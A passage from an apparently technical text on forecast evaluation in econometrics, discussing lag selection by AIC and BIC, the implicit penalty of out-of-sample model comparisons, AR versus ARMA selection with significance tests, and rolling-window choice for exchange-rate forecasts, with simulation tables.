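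The benefit for autoregressions was small. With a 20-year window, the version that estimates the correlation reduced the average relative MSFE of direct AIC forecasts from 0.964 to 0.957 at three months and from 0.945 to 0.939 at six months, but raised it slightly at 24 months. The simpler version was more useful for the factor models, where it lowered the average MSFE at every horizon with both windows.

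Neither version of the correction can compensate for a lack of data. In one set of simulations with 60 observations and forecasts 24 months ahead, the average squared error of direct autoregressive forecasts was 1.56 with ordinary AIC, 1.68 with the estimated correction and 1.95 with the simpler one. BIC gave 1.34, and an iterated AIC forecast gave 1.29. A 24-month regression on a 60-month window has at most 36 observations, each overlapping most of the others, so the corrections are probably unreliable.

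### Testing after lag selection

The critical values for nested models are derived assuming that each model contains the same variables at every forecast origin. Reselecting lags by BIC at each origin violates this assumption, but in some cases the effect disappears in large samples.

BIC and AIC add a penalty of g(n) for each lag to the logarithm of the residual variance, where n is the sample size. Mikusheva (2007), in lecture notes for a time series course at MIT, explains that if the true lag order is finite, g(n) must go to zero, or the criterion could leave out real lags even in large samples. But n·g(n) must go to infinity, or the criterion will keep selecting useless lags. For BIC, n·g(n) is log n, which satisfies both conditions, so BIC is consistent: the chance of selecting the true order approaches one. For AIC, n·g(n) stays at 2, so the chance of selecting too many lags never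 disappears.

A recursive comparison needs slightly more than this, because BIC has to select the true order at all P origins together, not just at each one separately. Mikusheva notes that BIC is also strongly consistent, which means that, with probability one, there is some sample size after which it always selects the true order. If R is large enough, the models are therefore very likely to have the correct lags throughout the evaluation sample, in which case the test statistic is the same as if the researcher had known the order from the start. The usual critical values then apply, provided their other conditions hold.

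This argument has several limits:

- **A finite true order.** In the inflation example, every lag has a non-zero coefficient, so there is no true order for BIC to find. The selected order would keep increasing as the sample grew.
- **Coefficients that are not too small.** Suppose a lag's true coefficient is always two standard errors from zero, however large the sample. The chance that BIC keeps it falls from 44% with 100 observations to 33% with 400 and 15% with 10,000, because the threshold keeps rising. Large-sample theory often uses coefficients of this size to describe effects that are hard to detect, and consistency offers no protection there.
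- **A large initial sample.** With 50 observations, BIC is more likely to omit the real lag in the table than to include it. A limit result says little about a comparison that starts at that point.
- **A predictor that always stays in the rival.** If BIC may also drop the predictor when it is useless, it will do so more and more often as the sample grows. The two models then make identical forecasts at most origins, and there is almost nothing to test.

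AIC has no comparable result. Each model may contain a changing number of useless lags, so the distributions for a fixed set of coefficients do not apply even in the limit. If both models always share the same lags, much of this noise cancels out, which helps in practice but does not prove that those distributions apply.

One alternative is to simulate the whole procedure. Marcellino and colleagues created 200 artificial versions of their data set in which the iterated model was correct, selected the lags again at every origin in each, and compared the actual MSFE ratios with the simulated ones. This accounts for lag selection because the selection is repeated in the artificial data. But they had to assume a true lag order, and for the BIC forecasts they used the one that BIC selected from the full sample. If BIC had chosen too few lags, the artificial series would have been simpler than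 the real ones.

Another option is to test the forecasts as the researcher made them, including the lag selection. Giacomini and White's test does this, but it requires an estimation window that does not keep growing. Pesaran and colleagues could apply it because they used rolling windows. The iterated AIC forecast was significantly better than the other univariate forecasts for roughly 5% to 15% of the series at 3 and 6 months, and 10% to 20% at 12 and 24 months. It was significantly worse much less often. For most individual series, then, the differences between lag rules and forecasting methods were not statistically significant.

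In a 2001 working paper, Clark and McCracken derived the large-sample distributions of tests for direct forecasts from nested models. Even without lag selection, these distributions depend on features of the data. A bootstrap worked reasonably well in their simulations. A researcher who combined direct forecasts with BIC could repeat the lag selection in each bootstrap sample.

### Choosing between BIC, AIC and fixed lags

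The argument for AIC is that BIC can leave out lags that would improve the forecasts. Murchison shows that a variable is worth including in a forecasting model if its true coefficient is more than one standard error from zero, because estimating a smaller coefficient adds more error than leaving the variable out. For a lag with a partial autocorrelation of 0.2, this threshold is reached at about 24 observations. AIC becomes more likely than not to include the lag at about 48 observations, and BIC at about 113. Between 48 and 113 observations, AIC therefore usually includes a useful lag that BIC usually leaves out.

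Evidence from macroeconomic series also supports AIC. In the study by Marcellino and colleagues, iterated forecasts with AIC had an average MSFE at least as low as that of any of the other seven combinations at every horizon. Unlike a fixed order, AIC could select short models for output and employment and long ones for prices. AIC also has theoretical support when the true order is infinite, because direct forecasts with AIC then reach the best accuracy possible for direct forecasts in large samples.

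Fixed lags avoid the noise from selection, keep the models nested and make the tests easier to justify. They work well if the researcher knows roughly how much memory a series has. For the 135 series outside prices, wages and money, no method had a lower average MSFE than iterated forecasts with 4 lags at any horizon. For prices, wages and money, using 12 lags instead of 4 reduced the average MSFE by 12% to 21%. A researcher should choose the number of lags before seeing the forecast results, since trying several and reporting the best has the same effect as split mining.

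BIC is also a reasonable choice. For the same 135 series, the average MSFEs of iterated forecasts with BIC and AIC differed by no more than one percentage point, and BIC performed best of all eight combinations most often at three months. It also protects against overfitting when data are scarce. In simulations with 60 observations and little predictability, Pesaran and colleagues found that BIC gave better autoregressive forecasts than AIC at every horizon, with both methods. AIC often includes useless lags, which make forecasts less accurate in those conditions.

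In Murchison's simulations with 50 observations, two lags gave the best forecasts although the true number was three, so selecting the true order would have made the forecasts worse. BIC usually selected only one lag, which was too few. But a researcher whose series resemble output or employment loses little accuracy by using BIC, and gains a benchmark with few coefficients and better-developed theory for testing. For inflation and wages, the evidence clearly favours AIC or a long fixed lag order.

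## AR against ARMA models: choosing by forecast record or by information criterion

In the previous section, BIC chose the lags within each model, and the recursive comparison then ranked the models. Choosing the model with the lower MSFE is also a selection rule, and like AIC or BIC, it weighs fit against the number of parameters. Its penalty is implicit, but it can be derived with simple algebra and depends on the initial estimation share.

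The choice between AR and ARMA models is a useful test case. An autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model adds past shocks to an autoregression. With one term of each kind, it is called ARMA(1,1):

y_t = φ·y_{t−1} + u_t − θ·u_{t−1}

The inflation example in the previous section is an ARMA(1,1) model with φ = 0.95 and θ = 0.8. Setting θ to zero gives AR(1), an autoregression with one lag, so AR(1) is nested in ARMA(1,1). A forecaster can choose between them by comparing their recursive forecasts or by computing an information criterion on the full sample. A third option is to keep AR(1) unless a test shows that ARMA(1,1) forecasts significantly better.

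### The hidden penalty

In the constant-mean example, the squared errors of the recursive forecasts add up to approximately

Σe² ≈ SSR_T − SSR_R + σ²·log(T/R)

where SSR_T is the sum of squared residuals around the mean of all T observations, and SSR_R is the same sum for the first R. If forecasting starts after the first observation, SSR_R is zero. Dividing by T and taking logarithms then gives roughly log(SSR_T/T) + log(T)/T, which is BIC for a model with one coefficient.

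Jorma Rissanen proposed selecting models by their accumulated squared prediction errors, a method called predictive least squares. Wei (1992), in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles*, showed that this sum also consists of a measure of fit and a penalty for complexity in more general regressions. He gave conditions under which the method is strongly consistent and studied when it is equivalent to BIC in large samples. The method has difficulties in small samples, where the first few forecasts can be very inaccurate. Wei proposed another criterion that avoids some of these difficulties.

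Most forecast comparisons start much later. To find the penalty for a fixed ρ, suppose the true mean is c full-sample standard errors from zero. As shown earlier, including the mean then brings an expected net gain of c²·(1−ρ)·σ² − σ²·log(1/ρ) over the evaluation sample. Divided by (1−ρ)·σ², this becomes

c² − log(1/ρ)/(1−ρ)

An information criterion with a penalty of g keeps the mean if its squared t-statistic exceeds g. The squared t-statistic averages c² + 1, so it exceeds the penalty by c² − (g − 1) on average. The two expressions are equal if

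g = 1 + log(1/ρ)/(1−ρ)

*Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series* (Ing, 2007) derives the same formula for series that follow an autoregression with infinitely many lags. Under the paper's conditions, selecting the lag order by recursive MSFE gives the same forecast accuracy in large samples as using an information criterion with penalty g.

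AIC's penalty per parameter is 2 and BIC's is log T. A recursive out-of-sample comparison has an implicit penalty of 2.39 when half the sample is used for initial estimation (ρ = 0.5), and this falls toward 2 as ρ approaches one. To match BIC's penalty with 200 observations, forecasting would have to start after about three observations.

### How often a useless parameter wins

If ρ stays fixed as the sample grows, so does the hidden penalty, and the rule never becomes consistent. Inoue and Kilian (2006) studied this case in *On the selection of forecasting models*. In the 2003 European Central Bank working paper version, they report that ranking models by simulated out-of-sample MSFE selects models with too many parameters with positive probability, even in large samples. Under suitable conditions, information criteria select the best approximating model among the candidates.

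Hansen and Timmermann do not report how large this probability is, but it follows from their limit distribution for MSE-F. A useless parameter lowers the MSFE if MSE-F is positive, which requires

Z₁² − Z₂² > a, with a = log(1/ρ)/√(1−ρ)

The left side equals (Z₁ − Z₂)·(Z₁ + Z₂), which has the same distribution as twice the product of two independent standard normal variables. The probability is therefore

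(1/π)·∫ K₀(u) du, integrated from a/2 to infinity

where K₀ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind, a standard function available in most statistical software. At ρ = 0.5, a/2 is 0.490 and the integral is 0.653, so the probability is 20.8%. The table repeats the calculation for other initial shares and compares it with an information criterion that has the same penalty:

| Initial share (ρ) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
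|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden penalty (g) | 3.56 | 3.01 | 2.72 | 2.39 | 2.12 |
| Useless parameter lowers the MSFE | 8.0% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Criterion with penalty g keeps it | 5.9% | 8.3% | 9.9% | 12.2% | 14.6% |

Two checks support these figures. First, the same integral gives a 5% probability that Z₁² − Z₂² exceeds 3.19, the value used earlier for critical values. Second, *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) reports simulations with an initial share of 0.5 in which choosing the lower MSFE behaved like a significance test at a level of around 20%.

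AIC keeps a useless parameter almost 16% of the time at any sample size, while BIC's rate is about 2% with 200 observations and falls towards zero as the sample grows. The recursive comparison matches AIC's rate at ρ = 0.32 and exceeds it for later starts, even though its penalty is always above AIC's penalty of 2. This is because its net gain varies more by chance. At ρ = 0.5, the net gain has a standard deviation of 2.8 on the scale of the squared t-statistic, whose own standard deviation is 1.4.

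With two useless parameters, the probability is ½·ρ^(1/√(1−ρ)), which is 8.3% at ρ = 0.2, 18.8% at ρ = 0.5 and 30.4% at ρ = 0.8. For AIC it is 13.5%.

A selection rule should also keep parameters that matter. For a true mean three standard errors from zero, the same limit distribution gives the following comparison:

| Rule | Keeps a useless mean | Keeps a true mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lower MSFE, ρ = 0.5 | 21% | 82% |
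| Lower MSFE and significant at the 5% level, ρ = 0.5 | 5% | 67% |
| AIC | 16% | 94% |
| BIC, 200 observations | 2% | 76% |

AIC leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than the plain MSFE comparison, and BIC leads to fewer of both than the MSFE comparison with a test. Both criteria use the full sample, whereas the recursive comparison effectively subtracts the evidence in the first half. This advantage depends on the example's assumption that the mean is constant.

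### The true model and the best forecast

Finding the true model is not the same as forecasting well. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, show that the expected squared error of an autoregression with k lags exceeds the noise variance by approximately

k·σ²/T + misfit

The first term is the error added by estimating k coefficients. The second is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the best values of those coefficients. A false model can therefore forecast better than the true one if its misfit adds less error than estimating the true model's extra parameters would.

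For example, suppose that φ is zero, so the series is a pure moving average. AR(1) is false unless θ is zero too, but its misfit adds only σ²·θ⁴/(1+θ²) to the expected squared forecast error. With θ = 0.3, this is 0.0074σ². ARMA(1,1) has no misfit, but estimating its additional parameter adds roughly σ²/T, or 0.010σ² with 100 observations. AR(1) should therefore forecast better until the sample reaches about 135 observations. With θ = 0.5, the misfit is 0.05σ² and ARMA(1,1) is better after about 20 observations. The actual crossover points may be later, because ARMA coefficients are hard to estimate when φ and θ are close together.

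Costantini and Kunst ran simulations across the whole range of φ and θ. With 50 observations, AR(1) gave the best forecasts over a sizeable area where θ was not zero. The area was smaller with 100 observations.

BIC's consistency, described in the previous section, does not guarantee the best forecasts. Forecasters may care more about efficiency, which means that the selected model's excess forecast error becomes as small as that of the best candidate as the sample grows. AIC is efficient if the true lag order is infinite. Ritei Shibata proved this in 1980 for forecasts of an independent copy of the series, and Ing and Wei extended the result to forecasts of the same series.

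The true order is infinite for any series with a moving-average term, as in the inflation example. But a forecaster rarely knows whether the true order is finite, which also makes it difficult to choose ρ for model selection. Ing found that the best choice depends on the series:

- If the true order is finite, ρ should approach zero as the sample grows, which makes the recursive comparison consistent.
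- If the coefficients decline exponentially, as in ARMA models with a moving-average term, a fixed ρ is efficient.
- If the coefficients decline more slowly, ρ should approach one, but gradually enough to leave a reasonable number of forecasts to evaluate.

Ing also proposed a two-stage rule meant to detect which case applies. The forecaster applies a criterion similar to BIC to an early part of the sample and again to the full sample. If both select the same lag order, the true order is probably finite, and the forecaster uses that order. If they differ, the forecaster uses AIC. With 1,000 observations, the early part in one version is the first 145.

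Ing tested these rules on simulated ARMA series, with 5,000 replications for each case. The table gives AIC's excess forecast error divided by that of each rule, so values above one mean the rule did better than AIC. The initial share for the early start was 0.19 with 180 observations and 0.14 with 1,000, and for the later start it was about 0.45.

| True model | BIC | Lower MSFE, early start | Lower MSFE, later start | Two-stage rule |
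|---|---|---|---|---|
| **180 observations** | | | | |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.9 | 3.59 | 2.21 | 1.34 | 1.86 |
| ARMA(1,1), coefficients 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| ARMA(1,1), coefficients 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Moving average, coefficient 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| **1,000 observations** | | | | |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.9 | 4.07 | 2.33 | 1.27 | 2.74 |
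| ARMA(1,1), coefficients 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| ARMA(1,1), coefficients 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Moving average, coefficient 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

BIC's excess error is about a quarter of AIC's when the true model is AR(1). BIC does worse than AIC when the series has a strong moving-average term, and with a coefficient of 0.98 its disadvantage grows with the sample size. In the second row of each group, no finite autoregression is correct, yet BIC still beats AIC, by 26% with 180 observations and 8% with 1,000. AIC's efficiency is a large-sample property, so it does not guarantee that AIC is better in a sample of normal size.

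The recursive comparison with the later start beats AIC for AR(1) data, even though it should keep a single useless parameter more often. This is probably because AIC's mistakes harm the forecasts more. AIC keeps a useless coefficient only when its estimate happens to be far from zero, which is also when keeping it does the most harm. The recursive comparison depends less directly on the full-sample estimate. For one useless parameter and ρ = 0.5, the average forecast loss from such mistakes is about 0.54σ²/T with the recursive comparison and 0.57σ²/T with AIC.

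### Adding a significance test

Many researchers prefer the simpler model unless the larger one forecasts significantly better. Costantini and Kunst studied whether this rule improves forecasts. They simulated ARMA(1,1) series with 50 and 100 observations and many combinations of φ and θ, with 1,000 replications each. With 100 observations, they compared AR(1) and ARMA(1,1) on recursive forecasts of observations 52 to 99, then forecast observation 100 with the model chosen by that comparison. They judged each strategy by its squared error on that last forecast.

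The strategies were:

- choosing the model with the lower MSFE
- choosing ARMA(1,1) only if it also passed a Diebold-Mariano test with normal critical values
- the same test with bootstrapped critical values, which are appropriate for nested models
- a test based on MSE-F, also with bootstrapped critical values
- Giacomini and White's test, using rolling windows of a third of the sample
- AIC on the full sample, without any forecast comparison

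All the tests used a 5% level.

With 50 observations, the bootstrapped tests improved the forecasts when the true model was AR(1) or close to it. They reduced the chance of choosing ARMA(1,1) unnecessarily from around 20% to about 5%. But they made the forecasts worse when the moving-average term was large, because they too often chose AR(1) when ARMA(1,1) was needed. With 100 observations, the Diebold-Mariano version helped only when AR(1) was roughly correct, and the MSE-F version made little difference.

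The Diebold-Mariano test with normal critical values and Giacomini and White's test did considerably worse. Both often selected AR(1) even when the moving-average term was sizeable. Normal critical values are too strict for nested models. Giacomini and White's test uses a hypothesis closer to the forecaster's aim because it accounts for estimation error, but it selects the larger model only when the evidence is strong.

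AIC selected ARMA(1,1) about as often as the plain MSFE comparison did, but was better at selecting it for the right samples. Costantini and Kunst concluded that AIC was at least as good as the bootstrapped tests and much faster to compute. They did not include BIC, but noted that Inoue and Kilian had found BIC better than the MSFE comparison over large parts of the parameter range.

Requiring a significant improvement from the larger model raises the hidden penalty. The plain comparison selects the larger model if MSE-F is positive, while a 5% test with one extra parameter and ρ = 0.5 requires MSE-F to exceed 1.56. The 5% level is a convention for testing hypotheses and has no special connection with forecast accuracy. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, ask instead which significance level minimises the MSFE when a forecaster decides whether to include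 unemployment in a model of UK inflation.

### When neither model is true

In practice, all the candidate models are usually false. Costantini and Kunst therefore also generated data from ARMA(2,2) models, which have two autoregressive and two moving-average terms, and compared AR(2) with ARMA(1,1). The two candidates are not nested, and each has two coefficients apart from the variance, so calling AR(2) simpler is partly a convention. But AR(2) is easier to estimate, and it forecast better in most of the 48 designs.

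The table shows the mean squared error of the final forecast in three designs with 200 observations. Some coefficients are zero, so the true models are simpler than a full ARMA(2,2).

| | White noise | ARMA(1,1), coefficients 0.5 and 0.75 | Cyclical series with a moving-average term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always AR(2) | 0.983 | 1.164 | 1.472 |
| Always ARMA(1,1) | 0.988 | 0.982 | 2.094 |
| Lower MSFE | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.496 |
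| With Diebold-Mariano test, normal values | 0.983 | 1.040 | 1.469 |
| With Diebold-Mariano test, bootstrapped values | 1.136 | 0.983 | 2.095 |
| With Giacomini-White test | 0.983 | 1.089 | 1.473 |
| AIC | 0.986 | 0.982 | 1.475 |

In the middle column, the benchmark is the wrong choice. Selecting the model with the lower MSFE is almost as good as always using the true model, but also requiring a significant Diebold-Mariano test with normal critical values raises the error by about 5%. In the last column, AR(2) is much better than ARMA(1,1), so the same requirement helps slightly.

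Bootstrapping the critical values had helped in the nested design but often made forecasts worse here. In the last column, the resulting forecasts were as bad as always using ARMA(1,1), and for white noise they were worse than always using either model. The bootstrap generated artificial data from AR(2), which was not the true model in most designs, but the method also did badly in several designs where AR(2) was correct. A researcher with real data cannot verify that the model used for the bootstrap is right.

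*On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test*, an earlier paper by Costantini and Kunst, counted how often the test with normal critical values helped across the 48 designs. With 100 observations, it improved the forecasts in 34 designs and worsened them in 10. With 200, it improved them in 25 and worsened them in 12. The rest were ties. These results favour testing, but mainly because AR(2) was usually the better model and the test made the forecaster more likely to use it. If ARMA(1,1) had been the benchmark, the test would have made the forecaster more likely to use the model that was usually worse.

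The nonlinear design used a model of US output growth by George Tiao and Ruey Tsay, in which growth follows one of four equations. The equation depends on whether output was rising or falling and whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. The simulated forecaster did not know this and chose between AR and ARMA models, with lag orders selected by AIC. The differences were small:

| Mean squared error (× 10,000) | 100 observations | 200 observations |
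|---|---|---|
| Always AR | 1.115 | 1.037 |
| Always ARMA | 1.133 | 1.044 |
| Lower MSFE | 1.113 | 1.041 |
| With Diebold-Mariano test, normal values | 1.112 | 1.038 |
| With Diebold-Mariano test, bootstrapped values | 1.123 | 1.040 |
| With Giacomini-White test | 1.114 | 1.040 |
| AIC | 1.131 | 1.041 |

With 100 observations, using the Diebold-Mariano test with normal critical values reduced the number of times the forecaster chose ARMA from 303 to 58 in 1,000 samples, but hardly affected accuracy. The forecast chosen with the test was closer to the outcome in 123 samples, the forecast chosen without it was closer in 122, and the two forecasts were identical in the rest. With 200 observations, the forecast chosen with the test was closer in 106 samples and farther away in 118, although using the test gave a slightly lower mean squared error. AIC did poorly in the smaller sample, so its good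 results in the ARMA(1,1) design do not hold in every case.

The earlier paper also tried an initial share of 0.75 in the nonlinear design. With 100 observations, the error fell to 1.106 without a test and rose to 1.114 with one. With 200, it was 1.042 without a test and 1.035 with one. The differences were small and inconsistent, so Costantini and Kunst saw little reason to use short evaluation samples.

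In their last design, Costantini and Kunst generated data from a three-variable model of the UK economy and forecast inflation. Always using AR gave the lowest errors, 0.174 with 100 observations and 0.183 with 200, compared with 0.197 and 0.206 for ARMA. Choosing between the models by MSFE alone gave 0.183 and 0.191, and adding a Diebold-Mariano test lowered these to 0.181 and 0.183. They conclude that the test reduced accuracy in this design, but these figures show a small improvement.

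Costantini and Kunst (2020) report in the abstract of the published version that tests gave some accuracy gains in small samples, but that the evidence against using them for model selection was stronger overall. Choosing the model with the lower MSFE, without a test, was best in many cases. That conclusion seems fair for a forecaster with no reason to prefer either model. If experience suggests that the simpler model usually forecasts better, as AR did in most of these designs, it is reasonable to favor it somewhat. The forecaster can do this directly by using an information criterion with a larger penalty.

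In all these simulations, the process generating the data stayed the same throughout the sample. Inoue and Kilian show that if it changes and the models do not allow for this, both the MSFE comparison and information criteria may select a model that forecasts worse than the best candidate.

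## Exchange rates: expanding and rolling windows

Exchange rates are a well-known example of economic relationships that seem to change over time. In 1983, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared several economic models with a random walk, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is. The random walk gave better short-run forecasts than any of the models. Other researchers confirmed this, and the random walk became the standard benchmark. It always forecasts a change of zero, like the zero forecast in the constant-mean example.

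Some economists have since reported that exchange rates are predictable, including Charles Engel, Nelson Mark and Kenneth West in 2007 and Tanya Molodtsova and David Papell in 2009. Their strongest evidence came from models based on the Taylor rule, which describes how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and output.

These results depend partly on the estimation window. Under the rolling scheme, unlike the recursive one, R changes the forecasts themselves, because each uses exactly R observations. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists the windows used in well-known exchange-rate studies, which range from 93 months (in Meese and Rogoff's work) to 216 months in monthly data, and from 42 to 104 quarters in quarterly data. Most papers report results for only one window length.

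### Exchange-rate models at different window sizes

Rossi and Inoue tested two models on monthly data for ten currencies from March 1973 to January 2008. Both models regress next month's change in the exchange rate on a constant and one predictor. In the interest-rate model, the predictor is the difference between the two countries' short-term interest rates. In theory, the currency with the higher interest rate should lose value. In the Taylor-rule model, the predictor combines the differences in inflation and in the output gap (how far output is above or below its trend).

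They calculated an encompassing statistic for every rolling window size between 15% and 85% of the sample, then took the maximum and the average, as Kolev and Karapandza later did with starting dates. The maximum and the average each have their own critical values, which account for the search over windows. In simulations with 200 observations and a useless predictor, a researcher who tried every window from 30 to 170 observations without this correction would have found significance at the 5% level in 20% of cases. Trying only five windows still gave a rate of 14.5%.

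The table lists the currencies for which each test rejected the random walk at the 5% level. Interest-rate data were available for eight currencies and Taylor-rule results for nine.

| | Interest-rate model | Taylor-rule model |
|---|---|---|
| Single window of 120 months | Canada, Italy | Canada, UK |
| Average over all windows | Canada | Canada, Portugal, Sweden |
| Maximum over all windows | Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, UK | Canada, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden, UK |

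Rossi and Inoue conclude that the evidence for predictability is much stronger when the test considers many windows. This is true of the maximum, which rejects in 13 of 17 cases, but not of the average, which rejects in only four, the same number as the single window. For most currencies, then, the models looked useful at some window lengths but not across the whole range. Canada is the only country for which all three tests find predictability with both models. No test finds predictability for France or Germany.

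The models tended to do best with short windows. Rossi and Inoue attribute this to short windows adapting faster to unstable relationships. But a shorter window also lets the evaluation start earlier. In one of their simulations, a predictor works for the first 80 of 200 observations and then becomes useless. A test with a 40-observation window detects the predictive ability 90% of the time. With an 80-observation window, the rate is only 23%, because the first forecast comes after the predictor has stopped working. A researcher can separate the two explanations by scoring every window length on the same dates, beginning after the longest window.

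In-sample tests are less sensitive to the timing of a break. In an earlier paper on structural breaks, Clark and McCracken showed that the usual F-test detects a predictive relationship that existed during any part of the sample, while out-of-sample evidence can be harder to find. An in-sample result may therefore describe a relationship that ended decades ago.

In the survey *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2019) describes the predictive ability of exchange-rate models as short-lived. This may be because investors adopt successful forecasting methods and trade on them until they stop working, as Allan Timmermann has suggested for asset prices generally.

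### One break in a coefficient

A simple example shows when a rolling window is worth using. Suppose that

y_t = β·x_{t−1} + u_t

where x and u are independent, with mean zero and variance one. There are 200 observations, and β changes once, by an amount Δ, after observation 100. The forecaster does not know this and estimates β by least squares.

If a fraction w of the estimation window comes from before the break, the estimate misses the new coefficient by about w·Δ on average. Its variance is about 1/n, where n is the number of observations in the window. The forecaster's expected squared error is therefore higher than it would be with the correct coefficient by approximately

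w²·Δ² + 1/n

Let the size of the break, Δ, be 0.4. At observation 140, 100 of the 140 observations in the expanding window are from before the break, so their share, w, is 0.71 and the extra error is 0.089. A rolling window of 40 observations contains no data from before the break, so its extra error comes only from the noise of a small sample and is 1/40, or 0.025. At observation 200, half of the expanding window is still from before the break.

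The table gives the average extra error over the 100 forecasts after the break, as a percentage of the variance of u:

| Change in β | Expanding window | Rolling, 80 observations | Rolling, 40 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.4 | 8.8% | 5.6% | 4.7% |

The expanding window is best if the break is small, even though its coefficient is wrong in every forecast. The shortest window is best only for the largest break. Strong evidence of a break is therefore not enough reason to discard the older data.

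For exchange rates, the small breaks are probably the relevant ones. A predictor that explains 1% of the monthly variation would have a coefficient of about 0.1 in this example. Knowing that coefficient would reduce the MSFE by 1%, but estimating it on 40 observations adds 2.5%. The random walk would then forecast better, even though the predictor is informative. Encompassing tests concern the population-level hypothesis, so Rossi and Inoue's significant results with short windows do not mean that the models forecast more accurately than the random walk.

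### Choosing and combining windows

Coefficients may also drift gradually. Suppose that β moves steadily by a total of D over the whole sample. The observations in a rolling window are on average R/2 periods old, so the estimate lags behind by about D·R/(2T). The extra squared error at the end of the sample is then

D²·R²/(4T²) + 1/R

which is smallest when R = (2T²/D²)^(1/3). With D = 0.4, the best window is about 79 observations if T is 200 and 126 if T is 400. The best window therefore grows with the sample, but its share of the sample falls from 40% to 31%.

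Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, prove that the best window is proportional to T^(2/3) for regressions with smoothly changing coefficients. The rule is not enough to choose a window, because the constant of proportionality depends on how fast the coefficients change. They propose the following procedure:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test does not reject this, use all the data.
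2. Otherwise, estimate the current coefficients with a regression that allows them to follow a linear trend within a longer preliminary window.
3. Make a forecast from these coefficients and compare it with the forecasts from ordinary rolling regressions of different lengths.
4. Choose the length whose forecast is closest.

The trend regression is less biased at the end of the sample, so its estimates can be used in place of the unknown true coefficients. When Inoue and colleagues applied the method to US output growth and inflation, it tended to improve on conventional choices, especially for output growth, where the coefficients appeared to vary more.

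Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann earlier suggested cross-validation, where the forecaster sets aside some recent observations and chooses the window that would have predicted them best. They also considered averaging the forecasts from several windows. Clark and McCracken studied combinations of recursive and rolling forecasts. In the example with a single break of 0.2, the extra error at the end of the sample is 0.015 with the expanding window and 0.025 with the 40-observation rolling window. A simple average of the two forecasts has an extra error of 0.0125, because averaging halves the bias of the expanding-window forecast and removes much of the noise in the rolling-window forecast.

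As with the lag order, the researcher has to repeat the choice at every forecast origin to avoid using future information.

Rossi advises against using tests for breaks in the coefficients to judge whether forecasting performance has changed, because either can happen without the other. If a predictor becomes more variable, for instance, it contributes more to the forecasts even though its coefficient stays the same. If two models share a coefficient that breaks, both may become less accurate without any change in their ranking. She recommends measuring forecasting performance over shorter periods as well as on average.

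### Starting early and weighting the errors

Another proposal avoids choosing a split by starting to forecast as soon as the models can be estimated and weighting each squared error in the MSFE. An ordinary split is the special case in which errors have a weight of zero before some date and one after it. Weights that rise gradually make the result less dependent on the choice of date.

For example, the table compares a weighted evaluation of the constant-mean model with two ordinary evaluations when the true mean is zero. The weighted evaluation uses 200 observations, starts after the tenth, and weights each squared error in proportion to the size of the estimation sample. The last column gives the number of equally weighted forecasts whose average would be equally precise if the squared errors were independent.

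| | Increase in MSFE from estimating the mean | Equivalent number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Start after 10, equal weights | 1.6% | 190 |
| Start after 10, rising weights | 1.0% | 149 |
| Start after 100, equal weights | 0.7% | 100 |

The weighted average keeps much of the information in the early forecasts but reduces the influence of those estimated from few observations. It also gives more weight to recent performance, which is useful if relationships change. However, the standard critical values for nested models assume equal weights, so the researcher would have to simulate new ones. The researcher would also need to fix the weights in advance, since trying several would be another form of split mining.

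### Testing methods with their estimation error

The tests for nested models described earlier concern the population-level hypothesis. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed a test of the forecasts a forecaster actually makes. It compares forecasting methods, where a method includes the estimation procedure and the window length as well as the model. In a draft of the paper, Giacomini and White (2003) argued that the existing tests were not necessarily useful for deciding which of two methods will forecast better.

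The constant-mean example illustrates the difference. With a rolling window of R observations, the expected loss differential between the zero forecast and the rolling average is

μ² − σ²/R

The two methods are equally accurate if the benefit of including the mean exactly offsets the error added by estimating it, which requires μ to be σ/√R, or 0.1σ with a window of 100. If μ is zero, the zero forecast is more accurate, and Giacomini and White's test can reject equal accuracy in its favour.

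A rolling window also keeps the variance of the loss differential from shrinking to zero. The estimated mean never converges, so when μ is zero the variance stays at roughly 4σ⁴/R, however many forecasts there are. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is then approximately normal in large samples, even for nested models.

Both results depend on keeping the window bounded as the number of forecasts grows. Under the recursive scheme, the expected differential is μ² − σ²/t, which changes at every origin. If μ is 0.1σ, the zero forecast is better before observation 100 and the estimated mean is better afterwards, so the methods are equally accurate at only one date. As t grows, the estimation error approaches zero, and a test of the methods gradually becomes a test of the models. If μ is zero, the problem of the disappearing variance returns.

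Clark and McCracken (2013), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, confirm that Giacomini and White's results cover rolling but not expanding windows. For vector autoregressions estimated on expanding windows, they knew of no theoretically justified test of whether forecasts made with estimated coefficients are equally accurate. But in their simulations, the tests designed for rolling windows seemed to have reasonable size and power with expanding windows too. A researcher who uses the tests this way is relying on simulation evidence for particular models.

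Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-Normalized Tests for Multistep Conditional Predictive Ability*, allow the window's length to vary from one forecast origin to the next, and even to depend on the data, as long as it never exceeds a fixed maximum. A window that expands to 20 years and then starts rolling would qualify.

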